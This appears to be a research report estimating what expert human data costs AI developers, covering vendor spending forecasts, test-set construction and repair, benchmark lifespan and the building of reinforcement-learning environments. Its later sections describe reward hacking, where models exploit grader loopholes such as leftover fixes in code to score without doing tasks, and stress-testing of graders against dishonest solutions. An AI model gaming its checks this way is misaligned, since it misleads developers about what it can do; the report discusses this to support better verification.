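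Zhu and Kang's result roughly holds when human data is compared only with final training runs. If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, they cost between $1.4 billion and $3.3 billion, and the four vendors' revenue was between 0.8 and 2.8 times that. This comparison makes sense for a company that already knows how to build a model and only has to pay for the last run, although such a company may also be able to copy its data cheaply from a stronger model. A frontier developer also has to pay for experiments, so human data costs it something like a tenth to a quarter as much as research compute.

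### Where spending is heading

The AI researcher Will Depue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that developers spend roughly $7 billion a year across vendors, excluding work they do internally, and expects data spending to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. The $7 billion looks like a sum of gross run rates. In mid-2026 Mercor's run rate was $2 billion, Handshake's was about $1 billion and micro1's was close to $500 million. Adding Surge at its 2025 level and Scale at its 2026 projection brings the total to $5.9 billion, excluding smaller firms, so Depue's figure is plausible if it is a run rate rather than a year's receipts. Spending would have to nearly double every year to reach $100 billion in four years.

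Depue argues that models get better when their size and training data grow together, but developers are running short of data. The useful public text on the internet is only about 300 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read), and developers have used most of it. They are also running out of hard problems with checkable answers. Much of what a model needs to know to do a whole job was never published, because it consists of habits and procedures inside companies, and he doubts that cleverer training methods can replace information that isn't in any dataset. He concludes that developers will treat data as being as important as compute and spend a significant fraction of their compute budgets on it. He also thinks the last datasets are worth the most, since a system that can do all of a job is far more valuable than one that does 99% of it.

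Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that spending on experts drives much of AI progress. He estimates that if each company's spending on human experts to make or label individual data points were fixed at about $100 million a year, AI progress would be less than 25% slower, so the progress now made in a year would take at most 16 months. He points out that this spending is small compared with what companies spend on researchers and especially on compute for experiments. He counts research into better data, such as finding a better mix of web text, as research, not expert labor. He thinks better training environments have come mostly from better AI and better engineering, and that AI is particularly good at speeding up data production. He argues that most labeling requires decent general judgment more than expertise beyond the model's own. He also thinks skills carry over reasonably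 well between fields without labels from each one.

Depue and Greenblatt could both be right, because Depue predicts how much companies will spend, while Greenblatt estimates how much slower progress would be if they spent less. A company with a $19 billion research budget would find it worthwhile to spend another $1 billion to make progress a tenth faster. Depue's total also includes licensed archives and private company records, while Greenblatt's cap applies only to experts producing individual data points. OpenAI's reported $1 billion for 2025 is ten times the cap, but some of it pays for software that Greenblatt would count as engineering.

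Depue and Greenblatt disagree about what produced recent gains. Depue attributes Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity and OpenAI's in mathematics largely to focused collection of training tasks in those fields. Greenblatt takes the same two fields as evidence against the need for experts, since Anthropic's models keep improving there even though the company doesn't seem to be hiring large numbers of mathematicians or security specialists to label data. Neither says how many people were involved. Both could be right if engineers and AI systems built most of the tasks. Mathematics and security may also need less expert time than most fields, because a program can often check whether a proof or an attack works, while a physician usually has to check a treatment plan.

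A developer could test this by training two models with the same compute, one with expert-made data from a given profession and one without, and comparing them on that profession's work. A performance gap that closed as models grew would support Greenblatt's view that skills transfer, while one that persisted across many professions would support Depue's view.

The evidence from budgets is weaker, and it points against Depue's idea that data spending will catch up with compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, around $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, it leaves an average of about $114 billion a year for 2028 to 2030. The $8 billion OpenAI planned to spend on experts and environments in 2030 would be about 7% of that average,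 slightly below the 9% in 2025. For data spending to reach $100 billion, about a dozen buyers would each have to spend as much as OpenAI planned to. However, the $8 billion plan dates from 2025, and vendors have grown very fast since then.

Sellers of human data are more optimistic. In December 2025, micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, said the market would grow from $10–15 billion to nearly $100 billion within two years, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*. Several months later, Depue's count for vendors was $7 billion, below the range Ansari started from.

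Vendor revenue will also become a less reliable guide to what frontier developers pay experts. Mercor's chief executive attributes its recent faster growth to ordinary companies that have begun to test and train their own models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of Mercor's financial documents, reports that the company expects makers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Mercor also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as pay for experts, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Direct costs would then fall from 67 cents to 44 cents of each dollar clients spend. If Mercor's revenue tripled, its direct costs would only about double, and the part that pays for work on frontier models would grow by less.

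## What it costs to commission a test set from experts

Developers spend part of their human data budget on test sets. Expert labor is easier to see in these than in training data, because test set makers usually publish the number of problems and often say who wrote them. In the identity, this work counts toward the hours spent writing tasks. Test sets also need work after they are written, because some problems are faulty and need repair, and developers have to replace a set once models solve nearly all of it.

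### Academic tests: GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

For *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) paid specialists who had or were pursuing a doctorate to write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other specialists in the same field and three skilled people from other fields then tried to answer each question. Writers earned bonuses for questions that the specialists got right and the outsiders got wrong. Each outsider could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average, so the outsiders' attempts alone took over 1.5 hours per question, or over 670 hours for the set.

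Pay could be much lower in those years. For *ExpertQA* (2023), researchers used a crowdsourcing site to recruit 484 people with formal training and at least three years' work in their fields. They paid $15 an hour, plus bonuses when the work took longer than expected. In the second stage, participants took an average of 13.83 minutes to assess a question and its answer, which comes to about $3.46 at the hourly rate.

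*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used prizes to attract questions. Its 2,500 public questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. The pool averages $200 per public question, enough for 1.8 hours at Mercor's average of $111 an hour, but at least 1,950 of the public questions earned no prize money.

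The organizers accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed to answer it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed, and the organizers chose the 2,500 public questions from those. That is 28 attempts for each published question, although some attempts were probably reworded versions of the same question. If an attempt took half an hour, contributors spent 35,000 hours, or 14 hours per published question, and earned about $14 an hour from the prize pool. A company that commissions a private test can't offer co-authorship and would have to pay much more for the same effort.

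Reviewing the questions added to the cost. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each of the 13,000 questions one to three reviews, and organizers and trained reviewers then chose the final set. Phan and colleagues don't give the reviewers' hours or pay in their account of the process. If each question got two reviews of five minutes each, the first round would have taken about 2,200 hours. At $111 an hour, that is about $240,000, nearly half the prize pool.

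Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that more than 70 mathematicians wrote it. By March 2025 they had produced about 300 problems in three tiers, from advanced undergraduate to beginning graduate level, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). A fourth tier added 50 harder problems. Every answer has to be a single exact number, so a program can grade it and the experts spend their time writing and reviewing problems. Epoch has published neither the total cost nor the hours per problem. OpenAI had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, and Epoch kept only 50 back for independent testing. That access makes the test more useful to the developer that commissioned it than to anyone who wants to compare that developer with its rivals.

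### Workplace tests: GDPval, FrontierCode and GDP.xlsx

GDPval, the OpenAI test with the 109-minute judgments, has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. Each task pairs a request, often with reference files, with a finished piece of work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that the writers had 14 years' experience on average and that fewer than 10% of applicants contributed. A general reviewer first checked that a task met the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation then checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could do it with the files provided, and a third reviewer worked with the writer until the task met the standard. Tasks received at least three human reviews and five on average. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the experts as "well compensated" but give no amount.

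Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimated the cost from outside. For each occupation they calculated

**30 tasks × 5 reviews × (109 ÷ 60) hours × mean hourly wage**

and added up the results. An occupation takes 272.5 hours, so all 44 take 6,600 reviews and about 12,000 hours. The total is $566,296, and each task accounts for about nine hours of review and $429.

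Wan and colleagues rate their confidence in this estimate as low to medium. The 109 minutes is how long experts took to grade finished work, and they point out that reviewing a draft task is a different activity. It could be faster if the reviewer only checks whether the request is clear, or slower if the reviewer goes back and forth with the writer. They also leave out all the time spent drafting and editing tasks because OpenAI didn't publish it, so they consider the figure a probable lower bound. Their paper promotes a much cheaper alternative, so they benefit if GDPval looks expensive, but leaving out drafting makes it look less expensive.

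Patwardhan and colleagues' data gives a rough estimate of the missing part. A professional needs 8.63 hours on average to do a task from the full set, so producing all 1,320 pieces of work from scratch would take about 11,400 hours. Together with the reviews, that comes to about 23,400 hours, or 18 per task, and raises the total cost at ordinary wages to about $1.08 million. Writers probably spent less time on the work itself, since they based tasks on real work products, and nobody would redo the longest one, which takes 605 hours. But they also had to write the request, prepare the files and respond to reviewers, and these totals don't include that time.

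The wage assumption affects the cost more than the drafting does. OpenAI thanks "vendor partners" for their help with GDPval, so a vendor probably took a share of the money. If experts earned $111 an hour and received 65% of what the client paid, the 12,000 hours of review would cost the client about $2 million, and the 23,400 hours about $4 million.

For comparison, Wan and colleagues had models write at least 50 queries for each of 43 occupations, for less than $1,000 in total. Model rankings on these queries had an average correlation of 0.67 with the GDPval rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. Wan and colleagues concede that GDPval's tasks are better. A cheap test that roughly reproduces a ranking also doesn't replace a judgment of whether a lawyer could use the work.

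*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most time per task of any test set with published hours. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and tests whether an open-source project's maintainers would accept a model's code, not just whether the code works. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each task. That is over 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work, and averages about 300 hours per maintainer if there were only slightly more than 20.

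Much of this time went into testing the grading criteria. A maintainer would imitate a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to get a bad solution past the criteria. The maintainer then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference, to see whether the criteria wrongly rejected it. Four more solutions were meant to earn scores spread between 0 and 100%. An experienced lead and a Cognition researcher reviewed the result, and most tasks went through several revisions. Cognition hasn't published what it paid. At $111 an hour, 40 hours would cost $4,440 per task and $666,000 for the set, not counting the time of Cognition's own staff. Cognition also uses the 40-hour figure in its marketing, and no outsider has confirmed it.

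Surge AI released one of the newest sets, *GDP.xlsx*, on 30 September 2026. It contains 70 requests about spreadsheets and data files, written by professionals in 13 fields, with 791 grading criteria (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026). The files hold 2.18 million filled cells. In 39 of the tasks, the criteria require every correct item and forbid any other, so the writer has to be sure of having missed nothing in the file. Every task passed three rounds of review. Garre and colleagues don't give pay or hours in their account of how they built the set. It would have taken about 1,240 hours at GDPval's 18 hours per task, or 2,800 at FrontierCode's 40.

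| Test set | Items | Writers | Pay or prizes | Expert hours per item | Review before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (2023) | 448 | Specialists with a doctorate or working toward one | Contract pay plus bonuses | Over 1.5 for outsiders' attempts alone | Two specialists and three outsiders |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 2,500 public | Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics | $500,000 in prizes | Not published | One to three reviews, then final approval |
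| FrontierMath (2024–2025) | 350 | Over 70 mathematicians | Total not published | Not published | Peer review |
| GDPval (2025) | 1,320 | Professionals, 14 years' experience on average | Not published; outside estimate of $566,000 for review | About 9 for review, 18 with drafting from scratch (both estimates) | Five reviews on average, at least three |
| FrontierCode (June 2026) | 150 | Over 20 software maintainers | Not published | Over 40, according to Cognition | Team lead and Cognition researcher, usually several times |
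| GDP.xlsx (September 2026) | 70 | Professionals in 13 fields | Not published | Not published | Three rounds |

The hours in the table don't rise steadily, because they cover different parts of the work, but the newer test sets have fewer and more elaborate items. At the same $111 an hour, a GDPval task costs about $1,000 to $2,000 in pay, and a FrontierCode task costs more than twice the top of that range.

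### Faulty items and the cost of repair

These costs hold only if every item works. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes FrontierMath's repair. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed the set, and by 12 June Epoch had revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set. The AI-assisted review probably missed some errors, although the two figures may not count the same kinds of error.

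FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025). Its literature-search agent compared the answers with published research, and human specialists then checked a sample. FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the answers conflict with peer-reviewed evidence. It also noted that the exam's instructions let reviewers skip a full check of an answer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The 29% can't be applied to the whole exam, which emphasizes mathematics. Still, spending an hour carefully checking each of the 2,500 questions would have cost about $280,000 at $111 an hour, and the organizers could have limited the check to questions that were about to enter the final set.

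In 2024, OpenAI paid developers to screen the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems drawn from real fixes to open-source software. In February 2026, it audited the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder, and leading models had seen some of the problems in training. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. The true share could be higher, because the audit skipped the problems that models usually solve, and some of those may have tests that accept wrong solutions.

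The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the original fixes, and a developer testing one fix has no reason to allow for other ways of writing it. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 242 coding tasks automatically, and their paper, *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, cites several audits that found the same problem.

Faulty items distort scores most when models are strong. If the 82 faulty problems reject every correct solution, a model that solves all the others scores about 84%. A developer comparing two models at 80% and 83% would learn little about their skill. A weak model that solves 20% fails mostly on sound problems, so the same faults hardly affect its score.

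Repair adds to the hours per sound item:

**hours per sound item = (writing and review + audit + share revised × repair time) ÷ share kept**

Of FrontierMath's 350 problems, 135 (38.6%) were revised and 338 (96.6%) were kept. The hours are not public, so suppose that writing and reviewing a problem takes 20 hours, auditing it takes 4, and repairing a faulty one takes 8. The result is (20 + 4 + 0.386 × 8) ÷ 0.966, or about 28 hours per sound problem. Discarding every faulty problem instead would leave 58% of the set and take 24 ÷ 0.58, or about 41 hours per sound problem. Without an audit, each problem takes only 20 hours, but that comes to about 34 hours per sound problem, and the developer doesn't know which problems are sound. Repair takes less time overall than discarding here because fixing a problem is much quicker than writing one.

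More review before release doesn't catch every problem. GDPval's tasks went through five reviews on average, and experts still rated 8.4% of them as underspecified. Cognition's method of attacking its own criteria is more demanding. The company says its test set makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading coding tests, but elsewhere in the same announcement the 81% refers only to wrong solutions accepted, and only compared with SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* covers a later version of the set and reports results on two subsets, while the original had three, so its scores may not be comparable with those from June.

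### How long a test set lasts

A test set is useful until the best models solve nearly all of it. When FrontierMath appeared, the best models solved about 2% of it, and people expected them to stay below 5% for years, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*. Within months the scores were between 10% and 25%. Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, about 14 months after launching it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

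Epoch didn't publish the corrected version of Tier 4 until June 2026, about eleven months after the launch, so it was useful for roughly three months. Scores cited before then came from a set that still contained the errors. An audit before release would have cost about the same and made the corrected test available for the full 14 months.

The cost of a test per month of useful life is

**cost per month = items × cost per item ÷ months of useful life**

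Tier 4's cost is unknown, but the $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam is public. If that exam stayed useful for as long as Tier 4, the prizes alone would cost about $36,000 a month. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year. If the exam had stopped being useful then, after 11 months, the prizes would have cost about $45,000 a month. If it had stopped being useful after seven months, they would have cost about $71,000 a month. The prizes come to $200 per question however long the exam stays useful.

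A developer that always wants a working test has to commission a new one each time the old one stops working. The table shows what it would take to keep replacing a set the size of FrontierCode (150 tasks at 40 hours each), assuming hours per task and hourly pay stay the same.

| Useful life of each set | Expert hours per year | Full-time years of work per year | Pay per year at $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
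| 24 months | 3,000 | 1.5 | $333,000 |
| 14 months | 5,140 | 2.6 | $571,000 |
| 7 months | 10,290 | 5.1 | $1.1 million |
| 4 months | 18,000 | 9 | $2.0 million |

If AI progress doubles in speed, a test set lasts half as long and the hours needed each year double. These amounts are small for a frontier developer, but they cover only one test in one field. A developer that wanted tests of this quality in 44 occupations, the number GDPval covers, would need about 226,000 expert hours a year if each set lasted 14 months. That is equivalent to 113 experts working full time.

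Hours per item will probably rise, however, because most of these tests accept only problems that current models fail. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam needed 28 attempts for each published question. If a new question becomes half as likely to defeat the models, the writing time per accepted question doubles. If the questions also stay useful for half as long, the writing time per month of use quadruples. The professionals who wrote GDP.xlsx each started from a piece of work on which models had failed them, and such failures will be harder to find as models improve. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the best score on that set, 38.3%, 28 points above the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two more jumps of that size would take a Google model to about 94%.

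Scoring by comparison can make a test last longer. GDPval's graders compare a model's work with a human professional's, and once models win regularly, OpenAI can replace the human work with a stronger model's. The test then has no ceiling, but experts have to grade the work of every new model.

Keeping problems secret also helps, since a model can't learn them in training. Surge published only three of the 70 tasks in GDP.xlsx, and Cognition doesn't plan to release the tasks in FrontierCode. But secrecy keeps outsiders from finding faults. FutureHouse could check the answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the organizers had published them. Buyers of a private set depend on its maker to pay for an audit and report the result.

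## Expert labor in training environments and automatic checkers

Experts' work gets more use in a training environment than in a test set, because the model attempts each task many times and a verifier scores every attempt. Developers increasingly train this way. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a Scale AI manager who put reinforcement learning at more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

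### Expert time per scored attempt

In the identity, a verifier cuts grading hours and adds to the hours spent writing tasks. Two ratios describe the trade:

**hours per task = (environment hours ÷ tasks in the environment) + writing and checking hours + upkeep hours**

**hours per scored attempt = hours per task ÷ attempts scored**

Experts spend environment hours on the simulated workplace that several tasks share, and upkeep hours on repairs after training has begun. If specialists spend 40 hours on a task, as the maintainers who wrote FrontierCode did, and the verifier scores 10,000 attempts, each attempt takes about 14 seconds of expert time (40 × 3,600 ÷ 10,000).

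Ten thousand attempts per task may be too high. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), who publish for Mechanize, a company that builds environments, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at a task in each training run, as DeepSeek-R1 did. They also assume that a developer uses the task in five runs, which they call a conservative guess. At the resulting 320 attempts, 40 hours of expert time comes to 7.5 minutes per attempt. The table also shows a 10-hour task, which is Mercor's pricing example, and a 3.5-hour task, the limit on one of its projects.

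| Expert hours per task | 320 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 39 seconds | 13 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 10 | 1.9 minutes | 36 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 40 | 7.5 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 14 seconds |

Even 7.5 minutes per attempt is far less than direct grading would take. At GDPval's 109 minutes per judgment, experts would need 581 hours to grade 320 attempts. The 40-hour task takes less expert time than direct grading once the model has made more than 22 attempts. The real saving is smaller because a reward predictor can also replace much of the direct grading.

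### Building an environment for professional work

In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk, Mercor's chief executive Brendan Foody divides an environment into the files of a simulated workplace, copies of the software people use there, and the tasks. In his example, a legal environment, lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on and outlined all the messages, emails and documents that would exist, down to the file sizes. Models helped fill in the outline. The lawyers' knowledge made the environment realistic, since an engineer would not know what a law firm's files on a shipping dispute contain.

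*APEX-Agents* (2026), a test that Mercor built in this way, has 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. In 凤凰网's account of the work, contracted lawyers, bankers or consultants play colleagues on an invented project, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data center business, and produce a hundred or more files. One worker recalled several 16-hour days in a row. Another team then writes tasks based on the files.

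Copying software for training environments takes engineers rather than specialists. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that environment companies hire overseas developers to copy sites such as DoorDash for about $20,000 each. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies and can reuse them for later models.

Next, a specialist writes the request, which can be very short because the files contain most of the information. The shortest healthcare request in *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of long professional tasks, is "Please draft a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M." An M&M is a morbidity and mortality conference, where clinicians discuss cases that went badly. The model has to work out from the files what the document should contain, so reviewers check that the files contain enough information to do this.

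Writing the pass criteria requires the most expertise. Foody says that someone writing criteria for a slide deck has to anticipate the different acceptable decks and the dozens of mistakes a model could make. Tasks in *APEX-Agents* average only about four criteria each, so each criterion has to be well chosen.

Someone then does the task, which shows that it is possible and provides a reference solution. This step takes as long as the task itself. For a set of office tasks in Google's software, *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates about three hours per reference solution, based on editing logs. *APEX-Agents* reports its experts' estimate of 1.82 hours per task.

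Specialists need to interpret the results of running models on a draft task, but they don't need to run the models themselves. Contributors to *APEX-Agents* could try their tasks on leading models while writing them. For *DSAgentBench* (2026), a set of 275 data science tasks, one person wrote each task and another ran an AI agent on it and checked the scoring program. Both approved 86% of the tasks at the first review, and they had to revise the other 39 or so.

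The last step is closing loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. Mercor runs the model on a task ten times, scores the attempts, and has AI systems and people check whether the scores match the quality of the work. A specialist has to judge whether a high-scoring legal memo is good, while an engineer can fix a grading program that exposes its answers. For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an AI agent looked for leaked answers and ran each task from start to finish, then two human reviewers both had to accept it. *AgencyBench* (2026) required a panel of four experts to agree unanimously on each of its 138 tasks. Neither paper reports how many hours this review took.

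### Published prices and hours

Several people at environment companies and model developers told Epoch AI in interviews that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Foody said that legal tasks typically cost $2,000 and that Mercor's prices range from $50 to $10,000. The last column of the table shows how much expert time each price would buy at $111 an hour and a payout share of 65%.

| Source | Item | Price or time | Expert hours the price could buy |
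|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Task, usual range | $200–2,000 | 1.2–12 |
| Epoch AI | Task, rare complex software case | $20,000 | 117 |
| Sequoia Capital | Mercor task, full range | $50–10,000 | 0.3–59 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Task, forecast for 2026 | A few thousand dollars | 18 at $3,000 |
| 凤凰网 | Time limit per task on one project | 8 hours, later 5, then 3.5 | — |
| Kourabi and Patel | Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Mostly engineers' time |
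| Epoch AI | High-quality copy of Slack | About $300,000 | Mostly engineers' time |

These conversions are rough, partly because prices also depend on who else can buy the task. Two founders told Epoch AI that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A $2,000 exclusive task may therefore have taken no more work than a $400 task sold to several developers.

Foody's worked example is a better guide to hours. A task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before its margin. Foody said some developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At ten hours each, one such buyer would use 1.5 million expert hours a quarter, compared with the 2.5 million he gave for Mercor's whole network in the second quarter. At $2,000 each, the same order would cost $100 million a month, or 60% of Mercor's monthly revenue at its $2 billion run rate. Orders of that size are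 probably rare or consist mainly of cheaper tasks.

Time limits can also understate how long the work takes. The retail specialist whose limit fell from eight hours to 3.5 had to write requests that models would fail. Other contractors told 凤凰网 that Mercor often tightens limits as a project goes on. One of them, a television writer, turned off the tracking software while he read instructions and worked unpaid when he ran over the limit, so the client's records show fewer hours than the task took.

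Erdil and colleagues base their forecast on the cost of compute. If each attempt at a task produces 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, 64 attempts cost $480, and five training runs cost $2,400. The $15 is what customers paid for Grok 4's output, and is probably more than a developer's own cost of producing it. Erdil and colleagues argue that spending $2,400 of compute on a $100 task makes little sense, because a poor task wastes the compute. They expect developers to hire full-time specialists who spend months learning a subject and writing tasks about it. Mechanize sells this kind of work. Foody's $2,000 is close to the bottom of their forecast, but Epoch AI's range extends well below it.

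Smaller buyers may spend more on tasks than on compute. Mercor trained an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 of its tasks with about $500,000 of compute, or $278 per task. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, according to Foody. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost a customer $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute.

### Automated construction

Developers can't pay specialists for every task they train on. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on about 2.2 million tasks in 147 environments. Paying specialists even $200 per task would have cost about $440 million.

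Code is the easiest material to convert into training tasks, because programmers leave a record of problems and their solutions. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. It kept those whose tests failed before the change and passed after it, and a model wrote the installation instructions. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original pull requests. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to train its V3.2 model.

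Lu and colleagues, in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, started from 5,851 recorded sessions of programmers working with coding assistants. Models grouped the sessions into 338 usable pieces of work, then wrote a task description, quality criteria and tests for each. After automatic checks, 242 tasks remained. Each took an average of 18.2 million input tokens, nearly 90% of them reused from earlier steps, and 1.77 "active worker hours".

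Those hours are almost certainly machine time. Models did every step of the construction, and about ten workers running in parallel completed the 428 worker hours in 44 hours. Lu and colleagues compare their 1.77 hours per task with FrontierCode's 40, but the ratio of 23 does not measure the human labor saved, because their human labor per task is unknown. Programmers did the original work for their own purposes, and researchers built and supervised the pipeline, but Lu and colleagues don't give hours for either.

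The tests are the weakest part. Lu and colleagues measured their accuracy on 30 tasks whose tests the pipeline had revised, comparing the test results with the judgments of GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model.

| Solutions written by | Version of the tests | Correct solutions rejected | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | First draft | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | After revision | 34% | 24% |
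| GPT-5.5 | First draft | 81% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | After revision | 49% | 30% |

These 30 tasks are not a random sample of the 242, so the error rates for the full set may differ. Four engineers reviewed a sample of tasks that the same pipeline had made from their company's code. They accepted the task description in all 52 reviews that got that far, but did not check the tests.

Expert-written tests also grade some solutions wrongly. Lu and colleagues ran the same comparison on DeepSWE, a set of tasks and tests that software engineers write from scratch. The tests rejected 28% of correct solutions from GPT-5.6 Terra and accepted 20% of incorrect ones. These tasks differ from the 30 above, but the gap in coding between experts and a good pipeline looks modest.

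Other pipelines use similar safeguards. In *AREX-2* (2026), a model turns code repositories and programming problems into environments. The system keeps an environment only if a known solution runs and scores well above a simple attempt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, built 30 tasks from working scientific and engineering programs and required a reference solution to earn full marks on every hidden case. These checks catch broken tasks but don't show whether a task resembles work anyone would pay for.

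Xiaomi has extended the method to office work. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), AI agents built imitation software, wrote tasks and split each task into yes-or-no criteria. Another agent reviewed attempts by stronger and weaker models to check whether the criteria captured task completion. Specialists can also contribute general rules. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), people write shared principles and severity levels once, and models derive the criteria for each request. This spreads the expert hours over every request, but shared principles can't include the facts of a particular case.

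### What generated tasks lack

Foody's main objection to automation is that a model can't reliably write criteria for work at the limit of its own ability. He says that if Mercor asked Claude Fable to list its own mistakes, it might get half the criteria wrong, which is too noisy for training. Mercor profits if this is true, but the results on generated tests also support it.

Foody makes an exception for a weaker model that learns from tasks written by a stronger one. *Agent-R²* (2026), which fits this exception, trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on about 4,000 generated tasks and used another model to score its work against generated criteria. The exception doesn't cover frontier developers, who have no stronger model to write their tasks.

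Model-generated tasks also depend on what people have recorded. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, notes that companies rarely publish complete workflows because they contain private data and in-house conventions. Its makers tried generating tasks with models but kept the method only as a source of ideas. Trained annotators made about 90% of the tasks. Most of these annotators were not specialists in the software and learned it from tutorials, documentation and practice, so some work that models can't do yet doesn't need an expert at $111 an hour.

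### Tasks that stop teaching

A model learns from a task by comparing its better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Epoch AI's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts and said that a developer might drop a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Foody considers a task ideal if the model fails at first but succeeds once or twice in 16 attempts.

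The expert time needed depends strongly on how many attempts a task supports before it reaches 70%. Suppose a developer wants a million scored attempts, and each task takes 10 hours of expert time to make. If each task lasts for 10,000 attempts, the developer needs 100 tasks and 1,000 hours. If each lasts for 320, it needs 3,125 tasks and about 31,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work.

An environment can be reused for new tasks, which lowers the building time per task. If a team spends 150 hours creating a workplace and its files, that is about 10 hours per task for the 14.5 tasks in an average *APEX-Agents* workplace. If specialists later write another 14 or 15 tasks for the same workplace, the building time falls to about five hours per task. Tasks that are too hard can also become useful as the model improves, so the time spent writing a task with a 0% pass rate isn't always wasted.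 But a 0% pass rate may also mean that the task is impossible. To find out, a second specialist has to solve it without help, which adds another full completion time.

### Loopholes and upkeep

Models also learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Epoch AI's interviewees named this as their main quality concern. In a coding task, for example, a model may find the fix in a later version of the code that the builder forgot to remove. One founder said preventing this takes "many many iterations". *Avalon-M1* reports loopholes, incomplete instructions or missing solutions in nearly all the publicly available environments it used, and these needed significant work to make them usable.

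Reviewing ten attempts reliably catches only common loopholes. If a model exploits a loophole in 20% of its attempts, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one case. If it does so in 1% of attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, and a reviewer would need to read about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the loophole used. Training then makes the model use the loophole more often, because the verifier rewards it.

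The expert time needed to check attempts depends on how thoroughly people read them. Reading ten attempts at 109 minutes each would take 18 hours, more than the ten hours it takes to make the whole task in Foody's example. With the criteria in hand and an AI system flagging suspicious attempts, a specialist might need 15 minutes per attempt, or 2.5 hours for all ten. If a developer repeats this 2.5-hour check for each of five training runs, upkeep adds 12.5 hours and expert time per scored attempt rises from 1.9 to 4.2 minutes. Mercor hasn't published how much of the review people do.

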